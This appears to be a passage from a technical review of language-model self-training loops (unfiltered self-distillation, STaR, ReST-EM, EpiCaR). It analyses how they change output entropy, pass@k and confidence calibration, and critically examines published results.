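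The result holds only on average and at the model's current weights. Any particular set of samples still changes the model, and the expected entropy can fall through chance alone, as it can when probabilities are repeatedly re-estimated. But if a loop sharpens a model quickly and consistently, the cause is probably something other than learning from exact samples. The standard loop departs from the ideal by truncating the distribution before it samples and by training on each answer twice.

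### Truncated sampling

If the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.95, top-p sampling at 0.95 always selects it. For example, probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.19 nats, but the training data will contain only the first token. Training on this data pushes the first token's probability up further, because the rare alternatives that would have balanced the push are missing.

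We can see the effect in a formula from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that survive truncation, $K_\theta$ the total probability that the model in training gives to them, and $q$ the distribution that the loop samples from. At a sampling temperature of 1, the expected loss for one token is

$$L(\theta) = -\log K_\theta + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

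The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares $q$ with the model's probabilities among the surviving tokens. These are identical when training begins, so the term is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The initial training signal therefore comes from the first term, which decreases as the model moves probability from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones.

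In Sumit and colleagues' loop, this process reinforces itself because a sharper model generates less varied training data, which sharpens it further. The leading token has a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of steps at round 0 and at 90% of steps by round 5. Over the same rounds, the share of the model's entropy that the truncated distribution retains falls from 81% to 64%.

Truncation can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct for a single round on its own unchecked answers to about 10,000 programming problems, one per problem, sampled with truncation and a changed temperature. The share of test problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the share it solved within five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%. The original model solved no more than 43.5% on the first attempt at any temperature they tried.

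They argue that at many points in a program only one token is right, and removing improbable alternatives there prevents errors. At other points, several good continuations survive truncation, and the model can still produce any of them. Overall entropy can then fall without the model losing useful variety. They did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the model's confidence rose by more than its accuracy.

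### Fitting the same answer twice

On the first pass, each answer is a sample from the current model. By the second pass, training has already raised that answer's probability, but the loop pushes the model towards the same answer again instead of drawing a new sample from the updated model.

Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and each training step adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size of 1, to the difference between their logits. The table gives the average entropy over all possible samples from the original model.

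| Training on this question | Expected entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.611 |
| One sampled answer, once | 0.594 |
| One sampled answer, twice | 0.552 |
| Two independently sampled answers, once each | 0.584 |

Training on the same answer a second time lowers entropy by more than twice as much as the first time. Training on two independent answers lowers it less than training on one answer twice, because the two answers sometimes differ and their effects then partly cancel.

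Sumit and colleagues tested both explanations by changing the loop. They measured the model's average entropy per token on the answers it generated for training. In the standard loop, this entropy fell 60% between rounds 0 and 4, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. The next table gives the average fraction of entropy kept per round and the amount left after four rounds.

| Version of the loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Left after four rounds |
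|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 0.795 | 40% |
| No truncation | 1 | 0.856 | 54% |
| Half of the answers, two passes | 3 | 0.881 | 60% |
| All answers, one pass | 3 | 0.944 | 79% |
| One pass, no truncation | 1 | 1.003 | 101% |

A single pass also halves the number of training steps, which could preserve entropy by itself. The version trained twice on half of the answers controls for this, because it takes as many steps as a single pass over all of them. The single pass still preserved clearly more entropy.

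With both single-pass training and exact sampling, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4. This matches the prediction from the zero-gradient argument, though the result comes from one seed. Chance variation between samples evidently had little effect, probably because thousands of answers shaped the same weights. On a logarithmic scale, single-pass training removed about 75% of the entropy loss and exact sampling about 32%. These add up to slightly more than 100%, so multi-pass training and inexact sampling seem sufficient to explain the sharpening.

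### Stable output entropy without stable calibration

Keeping the entropy of the written answers constant did not keep confidence constant on the multiple-choice test. The version with one pass and no truncation ended with a calibration drift of −0.073, so the model had become underconfident. This drift was larger in absolute terms than that of the standard loop.

The zero-gradient argument can't explain this, since it predicts no consistent movement in either direction. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently raises its confidence, while placing more of the training weight on tokens it is unsure of lowers it. They think these effects nearly cancel in a single pass with truncation, where the drift is −0.017.

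This account fits all their runs, but they developed it after seeing the results. The test also uses a different task from training. Training on short trivia answers might lower the model's confidence in option letters simply because it disturbs the weights the two tasks share. Separating these explanations would require measuring calibration on new trivia questions too.

### Losses that ignore confident tokens

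If training on confident tokens causes sharpening, a loss that gives them less weight should reduce it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) proposed such a loss in *ForTIFAI* as a remedy for model collapse. They had found that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it generated than to unseen text. They argue that this overconfidence narrows the model's output a little more each round.

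Their truncated cross-entropy ignores a training token if the model already gives it a probability $p$ above a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.9:

$$\text{TCE}(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \tau\\ 0 & \text{if } p > \tau \end{cases}$$

They also tested focal loss, which reduces the weight of confident tokens gradually:

$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.9.

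Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text in six stages. At each stage, the model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added a new portion of human text. They then gave the model pairs of true and false statements about the data and counted how often it assigned the true one a higher probability. They define failure as a score below 75% on the portion the model had rewritten most often.

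They report that truncated cross-entropy delayed failure by a factor of 2.3 and focal loss by 1.5, compared with ordinary cross-entropy. But their conclusion gives 1.7 for truncated cross-entropy, and interpolating between the scores they list for each stage gives about 1.7 for both losses. Both seem to help the model retain facts, but it's less clear that one is better. They didn't measure calibration, even though the losses are meant to counteract overconfidence.

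Sumit and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B five times on its own unfiltered answers. The following table shows the versions they ran with three seeds. Accuracy at round 5 was between 0.563 and 0.569 in all of them.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | AUROC | Average precision | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0, for comparison | – | 0.711 | 0.782 | 0 |
| Standard | 0.795 | 0.704 | 0.741 | +0.049 |
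| Half of the answers, two passes | 0.881 | 0.721 | 0.757 | −0.003 |
| All answers, one pass | 0.944 | 0.727 | 0.781 | −0.017 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.767 | −0.019 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.858 | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.000 |
| Focal loss | 0.969 | 0.742 | 0.811 | −0.132 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.902 | 0.742 | 0.798 | −0.069 |
| Half reference answers | 1.313 | 0.720 | 0.784 | −0.190 |

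Truncated cross-entropy kept confidence close to its calibrated level, which fits the explanation that truncated sampling causes sharpening. When the leading token's probability is at least 0.95, top-p sampling always picks it, but truncated cross-entropy assigns it no loss, so training on that token doesn't change the model. The model can still fit its less certain tokens twice, which may be why its output entropy fell almost as fast as in the standard loop.

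The entropy bonus lowers the loss when the model's predictions are more spread out. It is the opposite of the entropy penalty that Arazo and colleagues used for pseudo-labelling, and it had the opposite effect on confidence. Average drift with the bonus was zero, although individual seeds varied by about 0.016 around that. Training on half of the answers gave almost the same average drift, so a special loss may be unnecessary if the aim is only to prevent overconfidence.

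None of truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus or single-pass training raised AUROC significantly above the standard loop's. Single-pass training did preserve average precision almost completely, so the model's most confident answers remained nearly as reliable as at the start.

### Better ranking with too little confidence

Focal loss improved AUROC to 0.742, and the accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers rose from 0.867 at round 0 to 0.908. But it also made the calibrated model strongly underconfident, because focal loss, unlike cross-entropy, has a nonzero average gradient on samples drawn exactly from the model's own distribution. If the model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ on samples in those proportions is lowest at about 0.58 and 0.42. Each round therefore pulls the model towards a less certain distribution than the one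 that produced the data.

Training on two exact samples per question gave the same AUROC and about half the drift. Different answers to the same question keep the model from settling on either, which seems to soften its predictions and improve its ranking. With four exact samples, the drift grew to −0.129 and AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.737. The four-sample result comes from only one seed, but it gives no reason to think that more samples would eventually restore calibration.

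These improvements in ranking are less certain than the changes in confidence. The main comparisons used three seeds per version, and Sumit and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons. Focal loss beat the standard loop by 0.038 in AUROC (p = 0.009), but it beat training on half the answers by only 0.022 (p = 0.127). Some or all of the benefit could therefore come from fitting the model's own answers less strongly.

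Reference answers had the largest effect on confidence. When they replaced half of the generated answers, output entropy roughly tripled in four rounds and the calibrated model ended with a drift of −0.190. Raw ECE improved by 0.072 because the uncalibrated model had been so overconfident. Most of that improvement came in the first round, and later rounds partly reversed it as the model sharpened again on the half of the data it had generated. Measured from the calibrated start, the first round lowered confidence too far and later rounds partly corrected this, so someone who followed only raw ECE would wrongly conclude that the first round had improved calibration and later rounds had harmed it.

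Like filters for correctness, reference answers bring in outside information, but they did not raise test accuracy in this loop. In other experiments they still protect against collapse. A remedy that keeps a model's output varied can therefore leave its confidence badly wrong. The filter for confident answers, which made the model overconfident, also sharpened its output faster than a random selection of the same size. The model kept 0.830 of its entropy per round with the filter, compared with 0.881 with the random selection. This is expected, because the filter trains the model on its least varied answers.

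### Recalibration without labels

Much of the change is a shift in overall confidence, which a new temperature after each round can correct. Fitting a temperature normally requires labelled questions, but Sumit and colleagues use a method called entropy matching that needs them only at round 0. They calibrate the round 0 model on labelled data and calculate its average entropy over the test questions. After each later round, they choose the temperature that gives the new model the same average entropy on those questions.

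Entropy matching is a simpler version of the method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which aligns a fine-tuned model's confidence with that of the pre-trained model it came from. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that direct alignment can make the fine-tuned model underconfident because the two models sometimes choose different answers. When they do, the pre-trained model's low confidence in its own answer is a poor guide to how confident the fine-tuned model should be in a different one. Entropy matching compares only the averages over all questions, so it can't detect these disagreements. It may work well in this loop because accuracy changes so little between rounds.

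The next table compares ECE at round 5 with the original temperature, the temperature from entropy matching, and a new temperature fitted on labels.

| Model and training | Original temperature | Entropy matching | Fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, two exact samples | 0.112 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
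| 8B, standard, seed 1 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| 8B, standard, seed 2 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 8B, half reference answers | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Entropy matching helped most where confidence had changed most. It did not help the standard 1.7B model, but even a temperature fitted with labels hardly improved that model's ECE. Entropy matching's ECE was at most 0.010 worse than the labelled temperature's for every version except the one trained with label smoothing, where it was 0.102 compared with 0.081. Sumit and colleagues suspect that smoothed targets change the shape of the model's distribution in a way that a single temperature can't undo.

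Combining focal loss with entropy matching produced a model that ranked its answers better than one trained with the standard loop and was about as well calibrated. After entropy matching, Sumit and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.750 for focal loss and 0.699 for standard training, a slightly larger advantage than before. None of the changes to the loop achieved both good ranking and good calibration without entropy matching.

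The 8B results show that the correction can work on a larger, initially better calibrated model from the same family. However, the 8B runs did not include focal loss, truncated cross-entropy or the other changes meant to improve calibration. Sumit and colleagues also tested only confidence in option letters, and the effects could differ for confidence in whole answers or confidence written as a percentage.

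Entropy matching would be less suitable for a loop that makes the model more accurate. If accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.70 over several rounds, keeping average entropy constant would hold confidence near 0.57, assuming the distributions kept a similar shape, and leave the model about 0.13 underconfident. Correcting the temperature would require knowing how much accuracy had risen, which can't be determined from the model's entropy alone.

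## STaR and expert iteration with answers checked against the truth

Known answers can guide self-training without being added to the training data. In expert iteration, the model samples solutions, the experimenter keeps those that pass some check, and the next model trains on them. When the check compares final answers with the known ones, accuracy usually rises for several rounds, unlike in Sumit and colleagues' unfiltered loop, but the effect on confidence is much less consistent.

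### The STaR algorithm

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, designed the Self-Taught Reasoner for datasets that contain questions and answers but no reasoning. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every training question. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each question gets one solution.
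2. The loop keeps the solutions whose final answer matches the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model tries again. This step is called rationalization. If the new reasoning reaches the correct answer, the loop keeps it but deletes the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. The original pretrained model, not the latest one, trains on everything the loop has kept in this round. Zelikman and colleagues restart in this way to avoid overfitting.
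5. The newly trained model starts the next round, and the loop stops when accuracy stops improving.

Without rationalization, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. In one task, the model added two numbers of up to five digits and wrote out every carry. GPT-J initially solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, but it solved 32% after one round with rationalization. Overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 answers without reasoning. Without rationalization, the model generally did badly on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter.

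The next table gives percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

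On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Progress on GSM8K was slow. After 36 rounds without rationalization and another 10 with it, the final training set covered only 28.7% of the questions.

The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass. On a question with five options, a random guess passes 20% of the time. Sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Rationalization carries the same risk, because a model given the correct answer can generate a bad argument for it. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left rationalization out of ReST-EM, their version of the loop, after early tests with it produced many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning.

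### The filter under a perfect fit

Suppose the model in round $t$ gives solution $y$ to a question with probability $p_t(y)$, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The pass rate $a_t$ is the chance that one sampled solution is correct. Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. If the next model fits the filtered samples perfectly, its probabilities are

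$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{r(y)\,p_t(y)}{a_t}, \qquad a_t = \sum_y r(y)\,p_t(y)$$

For example, a model might give two correct solutions probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 and two wrong ones 0.40 and 0.30, so its pass rate is 0.30. After one round, the filter has reduced the wrong solutions' probabilities to zero, and the correct ones have 0.67 and 0.33, still at odds of two to one.

The size of this move, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

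$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{t+1}\,\|\,p_t) = \sum_{y:\,r(y)=1} \frac{p_t(y)}{a_t}\ln\frac{1}{a_t} = \ln\frac{1}{a_t}$$

A question with a pass rate of 0.30 requires a move of ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats. The move is only 0.11 nats at a pass rate of 0.90, and 4.61 nats at 0.01. In each case, one round completes the move. All samples in the next round are correct, so the filter removes nothing and the loop becomes unfiltered.

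Filtering for correct answers always lowers the entropy of the final answer, to zero in this ideal case, but it can raise the entropy of the full solutions, making the model's reasoning more varied. For example, if one wrong solution has a probability of 0.90 and ten correct ones have 0.01 each, removing the wrong solution raises the entropy from 0.56 to 2.30 nats.

### What later rounds can add

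In practice, training fits the model only partly to the filtered data. Suppose each round moves the model halfway from its current distribution to the filtered one. If each round continues from the previous model, the pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.65, 0.83 and 0.91 over three rounds. If each round restarts from the base model, as in STaR and ReST-EM, the pass rate reaches 0.65 in the first round and stays there, because the correct solutions keep their relative odds and every round therefore trains on the same target distribution.

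A loop that restarts therefore needs another source of improvement, most obviously that training on some questions can help with others. If the model has a pass rate of 0.01 on a hard question, 32 samples have a 28% chance of including at least one correct solution. If practice on easier questions raises the pass rate to 0.05, the chance rises to 81%, and the hard question will probably contribute training data in the next round. The staged progress on addition problems without rationalization fits this pattern.

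Easy questions can supply many more training solutions than hard ones. With 32 samples per question, a pass rate of 0.9 yields about 29 correct solutions, while a pass rate of 0.1 yields about 3. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per question, which reduces the ratio in this example from 9:1 to about 3:1.

The number of examples isn't the same as the strength of the push they give. The zero-gradient argument for unfiltered samples extends to filtered ones:

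$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y r(y)\,p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, a$$

Without a filter, $r$ is always 1 and the right-hand side is zero. With the filter, the average update is towards a higher pass rate. If a single logit separates right from wrong, its gradient is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99. The model should therefore improve most at first on questions of medium difficulty. Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on questions that the base model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, although their cap and repeated training steps make the real loop more complicated than this calculation.

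A question that the model already answers correctly almost every time does little, on average, to improve its accuracy, but it still adds many examples to the training set. Truncated sampling and repeated passes can sharpen the model on those examples, as they do in the unfiltered loop.

### Where accuracy stops rising

Singh and colleagues used ReST-EM to train PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. On MATH, test accuracy rose most in the first round and only slightly afterwards. The largest model reached 41.0% in round 2 and 41.9% in round 3. On APPS, most of the gain came in round 1, and test accuracy fell in round 2. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily on both datasets, so the researchers suspect overfitting, which would be worse on APPS because it is smaller.

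A single round with three times as many solutions per MATH problem reached 40.3%, lower than either the second or third round of the normal loop, so repetition helped a little beyond supplying more data. Models that restarted from the base model did about as well on APPS as models that continued from the previous round, but much better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, compared three open models on four tasks. They first fine-tuned each model on the solutions supplied with the dataset to produce the round 0 model. In every later round, they sampled 50 solutions per question from the latest model and trained it further on the correct ones. The table shows percentage accuracy at round 0 and in the best later round. MBPP is a set of short Python problems.

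| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 65.4 → 72.2 | 41.6 → 53.9 | 5.9 → 8.1 | 19.0 → 21.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4 → 77.8 | 61.8 → 68.9 | 11.6 → 15.4 | 35.2 → 35.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 75.4 → 78.1 | 66.4 → 69.1 | 15.3 → 18.7 | 44.2 → 44.8 |

Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after three or four rounds of self-training. The researchers picked the best round by its test accuracy, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new questions. The smallest gains are negligible, such as 0.6 points on MBPP, which is three problems out of 500.

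*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer run of nine rounds, each with 500 training steps. Mistral-7B sampled 32 solutions to every MATH problem and trained on the correct ones. It became clearly more accurate than a model fine-tuned only on the supplied solutions, but it improved less with each round.

### Less variety, and what happens to pass@k

The probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct is called pass@k. If a question has pass rate $a$ and the samples are independent, this is

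$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-a)^k$$

Average pass@1 over a set of questions can rise while average pass@k falls. Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.5 and 0.1 on two questions, and training changes them to 0.9 and 0.01. Average pass@1 rises from 30% to 45.5%, but average pass@32 falls from 98% to 64%, because the model now solves the harder question in only 1% of attempts.

Zeng and colleagues measured how often 32 samples contained at least a given number of different correct solutions. Over nine rounds, these rates first rose and then fell. When they required only one correct solution (ordinary pass@32), the final score was close to that of the model fine-tuned on supplied solutions. Most of the earlier improvement in pass@32 had disappeared, even though the model's single best guess was better.

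Singh and colleagues reached a more favourable result. After ReST-EM, the largest PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every $k$ tested, though the advantage was usually greatest at $k = 1$. Its accuracy on MATH with majority voting over 64 samples also rose from 44.02% to 48.82%. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Singh and colleagues ran fewer rounds, restarted training each round and compared the result with a model that had no fine-tuning, whereas Zeng and colleagues compared theirs with a fine-tuned model.

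Wu and colleagues tested whether later rounds teach a model to solve new problems. They took the test problems that Mistral-7B had failed at round 0 but solved in a later round, then gave the round 0 model up to 64 more attempts at each one. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the loop mostly teaches the model to select correct answers it could already produce. This is convincing for mathematics, but much less so for CommonsenseQA, where 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the correct one.

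The solutions also became less varied. Wu and colleagues found that the variety of word sequences, meanings and equations in the samples fell over the rounds, for both correct and incorrect solutions. Zeng and colleagues found a steep fall in the proportion of distinct equations among correct solutions.

The filter can't fully explain the loss, because a model that fit the filtered solutions perfectly would keep the same odds among correct solutions. Sampling probably contributed in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used a temperature of 0.75, top-p truncation at 0.95 and three passes over the data. If a model chose between two correct options at odds of two to one, four rounds of sampling at a temperature of 0.75 and fitting the samples perfectly would raise the odds to about nine to one. Low temperature isn't required, though, because Zeng and colleagues saw the loss when sampling at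 a temperature of 1.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the answer favours similar reasoning paths. When they added a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, the variety of correct solutions no longer declined. Their full method, B-STaR, also sets a new sampling temperature and score threshold before each round. The goal is to generate many correct solutions per question and have a high proportion of correct solutions among those kept. They report higher accuracy than with fixed settings and no notable decline in pass@32.

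Less variety can also come with worse performance on unfamiliar problems. When Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K, its accuracy on the harder algebra problems in MATH fell over the rounds. But when they trained LLaMA2-70B on GSM8K with a loop that also used wrong solutions, its accuracy on MATH improved somewhat, so the harm may depend on model size.

### How a correctness filter could cause overconfidence

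A model that fits the filtered data perfectly gives correct answers a probability of 1 on the training questions, so it is both certain and right. Calibration problems arise on new questions, where no filter removes the wrong answers. There, the uneven number of solutions per training question matters more than the filter itself.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.80. It is right on 80% of questions, so it is calibrated. When the preferred answer is right, 80% of the samples pass the filter. When it is wrong, only 20% do. Preferred answers therefore make up

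$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.94$$

of all the solutions that pass. If the next model fits this data but can't tell which of its preferred answers are wrong, it gives them a probability of 0.94, although its accuracy is still 0.80. Each further round multiplies the odds by another factor of four.

The table shows three ways of selecting the correct solutions from 32 samples. The calculation assumes that every question yields at least one.

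| Round | All correct solutions | At most ten per question | Same number per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

When every question has the same number of solutions in the data, each question's true answer appears equally often, as it would with ordinary labels, and the model stays calibrated. If the model had started overconfident at 0.95, one round of training on data selected this way would have lowered its confidence to 0.80.

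Without rationalization, the original version of STaR has the opposite problem. Greedy decoding produces only the model's preferred answers, and the filter keeps only the correct ones, so the model trains only on preferred answers and its confidence rises to 1 in one round. Rationalization adds back questions where the preferred answer was wrong. If it succeeded on all of them, confidence would return to 0.80. In Zelikman and colleagues' CommonsenseQA experiment, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided and rationalization added another 8.5%, which left out 13.3%. They did not measure calibration.

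### Calibration after three rounds of STaR

Yeom and colleagues measured calibration before and after three rounds of STaR on MATH. They measured confidence as the probability the model gives to "yes" in a yes-or-no judgement. STaR does not train on these judgements, so any change in this confidence is a side effect of training on solutions. The example above is about the probability of an answer, so it cannot predict how the probability of "yes" will change.

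They also tested the models on GSM8K without further training. Each entry in the table compares the base model with the model after STaR.

| Model | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH ECE | MATH AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 → 3.5 | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 | 0.841 → 0.840 | 0.545 → 0.478 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 → 7.4 | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 | 0.303 → 0.284 | 0.527 → 0.497 |
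| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 → 13.5 | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 | 0.329 → 0.338 | 0.565 → 0.561 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 → 38.2 | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 | 0.445 → 0.541 | 0.490 → 0.493 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 → 43.2 | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 | 0.364 → 0.099 | 0.611 → 0.693 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 → 49.5 | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 | 0.215 → 0.215 | 0.654 → 0.678 |

Yeom and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost". On MATH, ECE rose in three models and fell in three. On GSM8K, it rose in two, fell in three and stayed the same in one. AUROC improved in seven of these twelve comparisons, but it fell for both models they tested on programming problems, from 0.551 to 0.523 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.622 to 0.577 for Qwen-3-8B.

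Most of the changes in ECE are also very small. The Llama models' accuracy on MATH moved by about 0.2 points or less, so three rounds may have changed these models too little to test the claim. The MATH results are also in some doubt because Yeom and colleagues report a training set of 12,500 problems, which is the size of the usual training and test sets combined. This may be an error in the description, but if they did train on all 12,500, the training data included the test problems.

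Qwen-3-4B's ECE nearly tripled on MATH but fell by almost three quarters on GSM8K. A general rise in confidence could explain both changes. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, because confidence can't exceed 1. The base model got 14.9% of GSM8K problems wrong, so at least 0.215 of its ECE of 0.364 must have come from underconfidence. Higher confidence would therefore have improved calibration on GSM8K but worsened it on MATH, where the model was already well calibrated and right only about 40% of the time.

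The same reasoning shows that Yeom and colleagues' account of overconfidence does not fit every model. After STaR, Qwen-3-1.7B got 21.5% of GSM8K problems wrong but had an ECE of 0.541. At least 0.326 of that calibration error was underconfidence.

They also measured confidence by agreement among samples, on 500 MATH problems. With 30 samples per problem, Qwen-3-4B's majority vote was right 54.6% of the time both before and after STaR, but its ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.123. This model's calibration on MATH therefore got worse by both measures of confidence. Across the six models, however, agreement ECE again rose in three and fell in three, while AUROC improved in five.

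Yeom and colleagues report calibration only at the start and end of training, so it is unclear at which round it began to worsen. They also averaged the weights of the base and final models in different proportions. As the final model's share rose from zero to one in steps of 0.2, Qwen-3-4B's ECE on MATH went from 0.093 to 0.102, 0.143, 0.191, 0.240 and 0.273. This steady rise is compatible with gradual damage over the rounds, but a model with averaged weights is not the same as a model from an intermediate round.

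### Training on wrong attempts too

STaR discards attempts that are still wrong after rationalization. Yeom and colleagues' method, EpiCaR, uses them to teach the model to judge its own work. Each correct solution becomes a training example for reasoning, and every sampled solution becomes an example of the question "is this correct?", with "yes" or "no" as the target. The model trains on both kinds of example at once, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

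The mixture depends on the model's accuracy. With a pass rate of 13%, 100 sampled solutions produce 13 reasoning examples, 13 judgements of "yes" and 87 of "no". As the model improves, the share of reasoning examples and of "yes" answers grows without the experimenter adjusting it.

The next table compares the base models with the models after three rounds of EpiCaR.

| Model | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH ECE | MATH AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
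|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 → 3.3 | 0.841 → 0.871 | 0.525 → 0.573 | 0.841 → 0.922 | 0.545 → 0.645 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 → 8.6 | 0.376 → 0.108 | 0.555 → 0.568 | 0.303 → 0.020 | 0.527 → 0.606 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 → 14.4 | 0.496 → 0.415 | 0.544 → 0.595 | 0.329 → 0.223 | 0.565 → 0.565 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 → 42.3 | 0.101 → 0.297 | 0.408 → 0.637 | 0.445 → 0.671 | 0.490 → 0.660 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 → 43.5 | 0.093 → 0.137 | 0.676 → 0.835 | 0.364 → 0.132 | 0.611 → 0.756 |
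| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 → 49.8 | 0.196 → 0.131 | 0.727 → 0.797 | 0.215 → 0.364 | 0.654 → 0.722 |

EpiCaR's most reliable benefit is in ranking, with a higher AUROC than STaR in all twelve comparisons here and in both tests on programming problems. It had a lower ECE than STaR for four of the six models on MATH but for only two on GSM8K. Besides the damage to Qwen-3-1.7B, EpiCaR left Qwen-3-8B much worse calibrated on GSM8K than STaR did, with an ECE of 0.364 instead of 0.215.

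A model can also reach a low ECE without learning much about which of its solutions are correct. After EpiCaR, Llama-3-3B solves only 8.6% of the MATH problems. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.086, its Brier score would be 0.078, which is better than its actual score of 0.097. Much of its improvement may therefore come from learning that it is usually wrong. The two larger Qwen models learned more than their average accuracy, since their Brier scores of 0.193 and 0.206 are better than the roughly 0.25 they would get by always stating that average.

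Yeom and colleagues suggest that the training teaches models to distinguish right from wrong solutions without matching their level of confidence to their accuracy. The change of dataset may explain part of the miscalibration on GSM8K. Qwen-3-8B learned to judge its work on MATH, where about half of its answers are right, but it solves 89.5% of GSM8K problems. If it still expected half of its answers to be right, it would be underconfident by about 0.40, close to the observed ECE of 0.364. This can't be the full explanation, because Qwen-3-4B faced a similar change in difficulty and had an ECE of only 0.132.

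Even on MATH, more of this training does not always improve calibration. Yeom and colleagues averaged the weights of the base and final versions of Qwen-3-8B in different proportions. ECE fell from 0.196 for the base model to 0.112 when the final model made up 60% of the average, then rose to 0.131 for the final model alone. The Brier score improved throughout, and AUROC rose after a slight initial dip.

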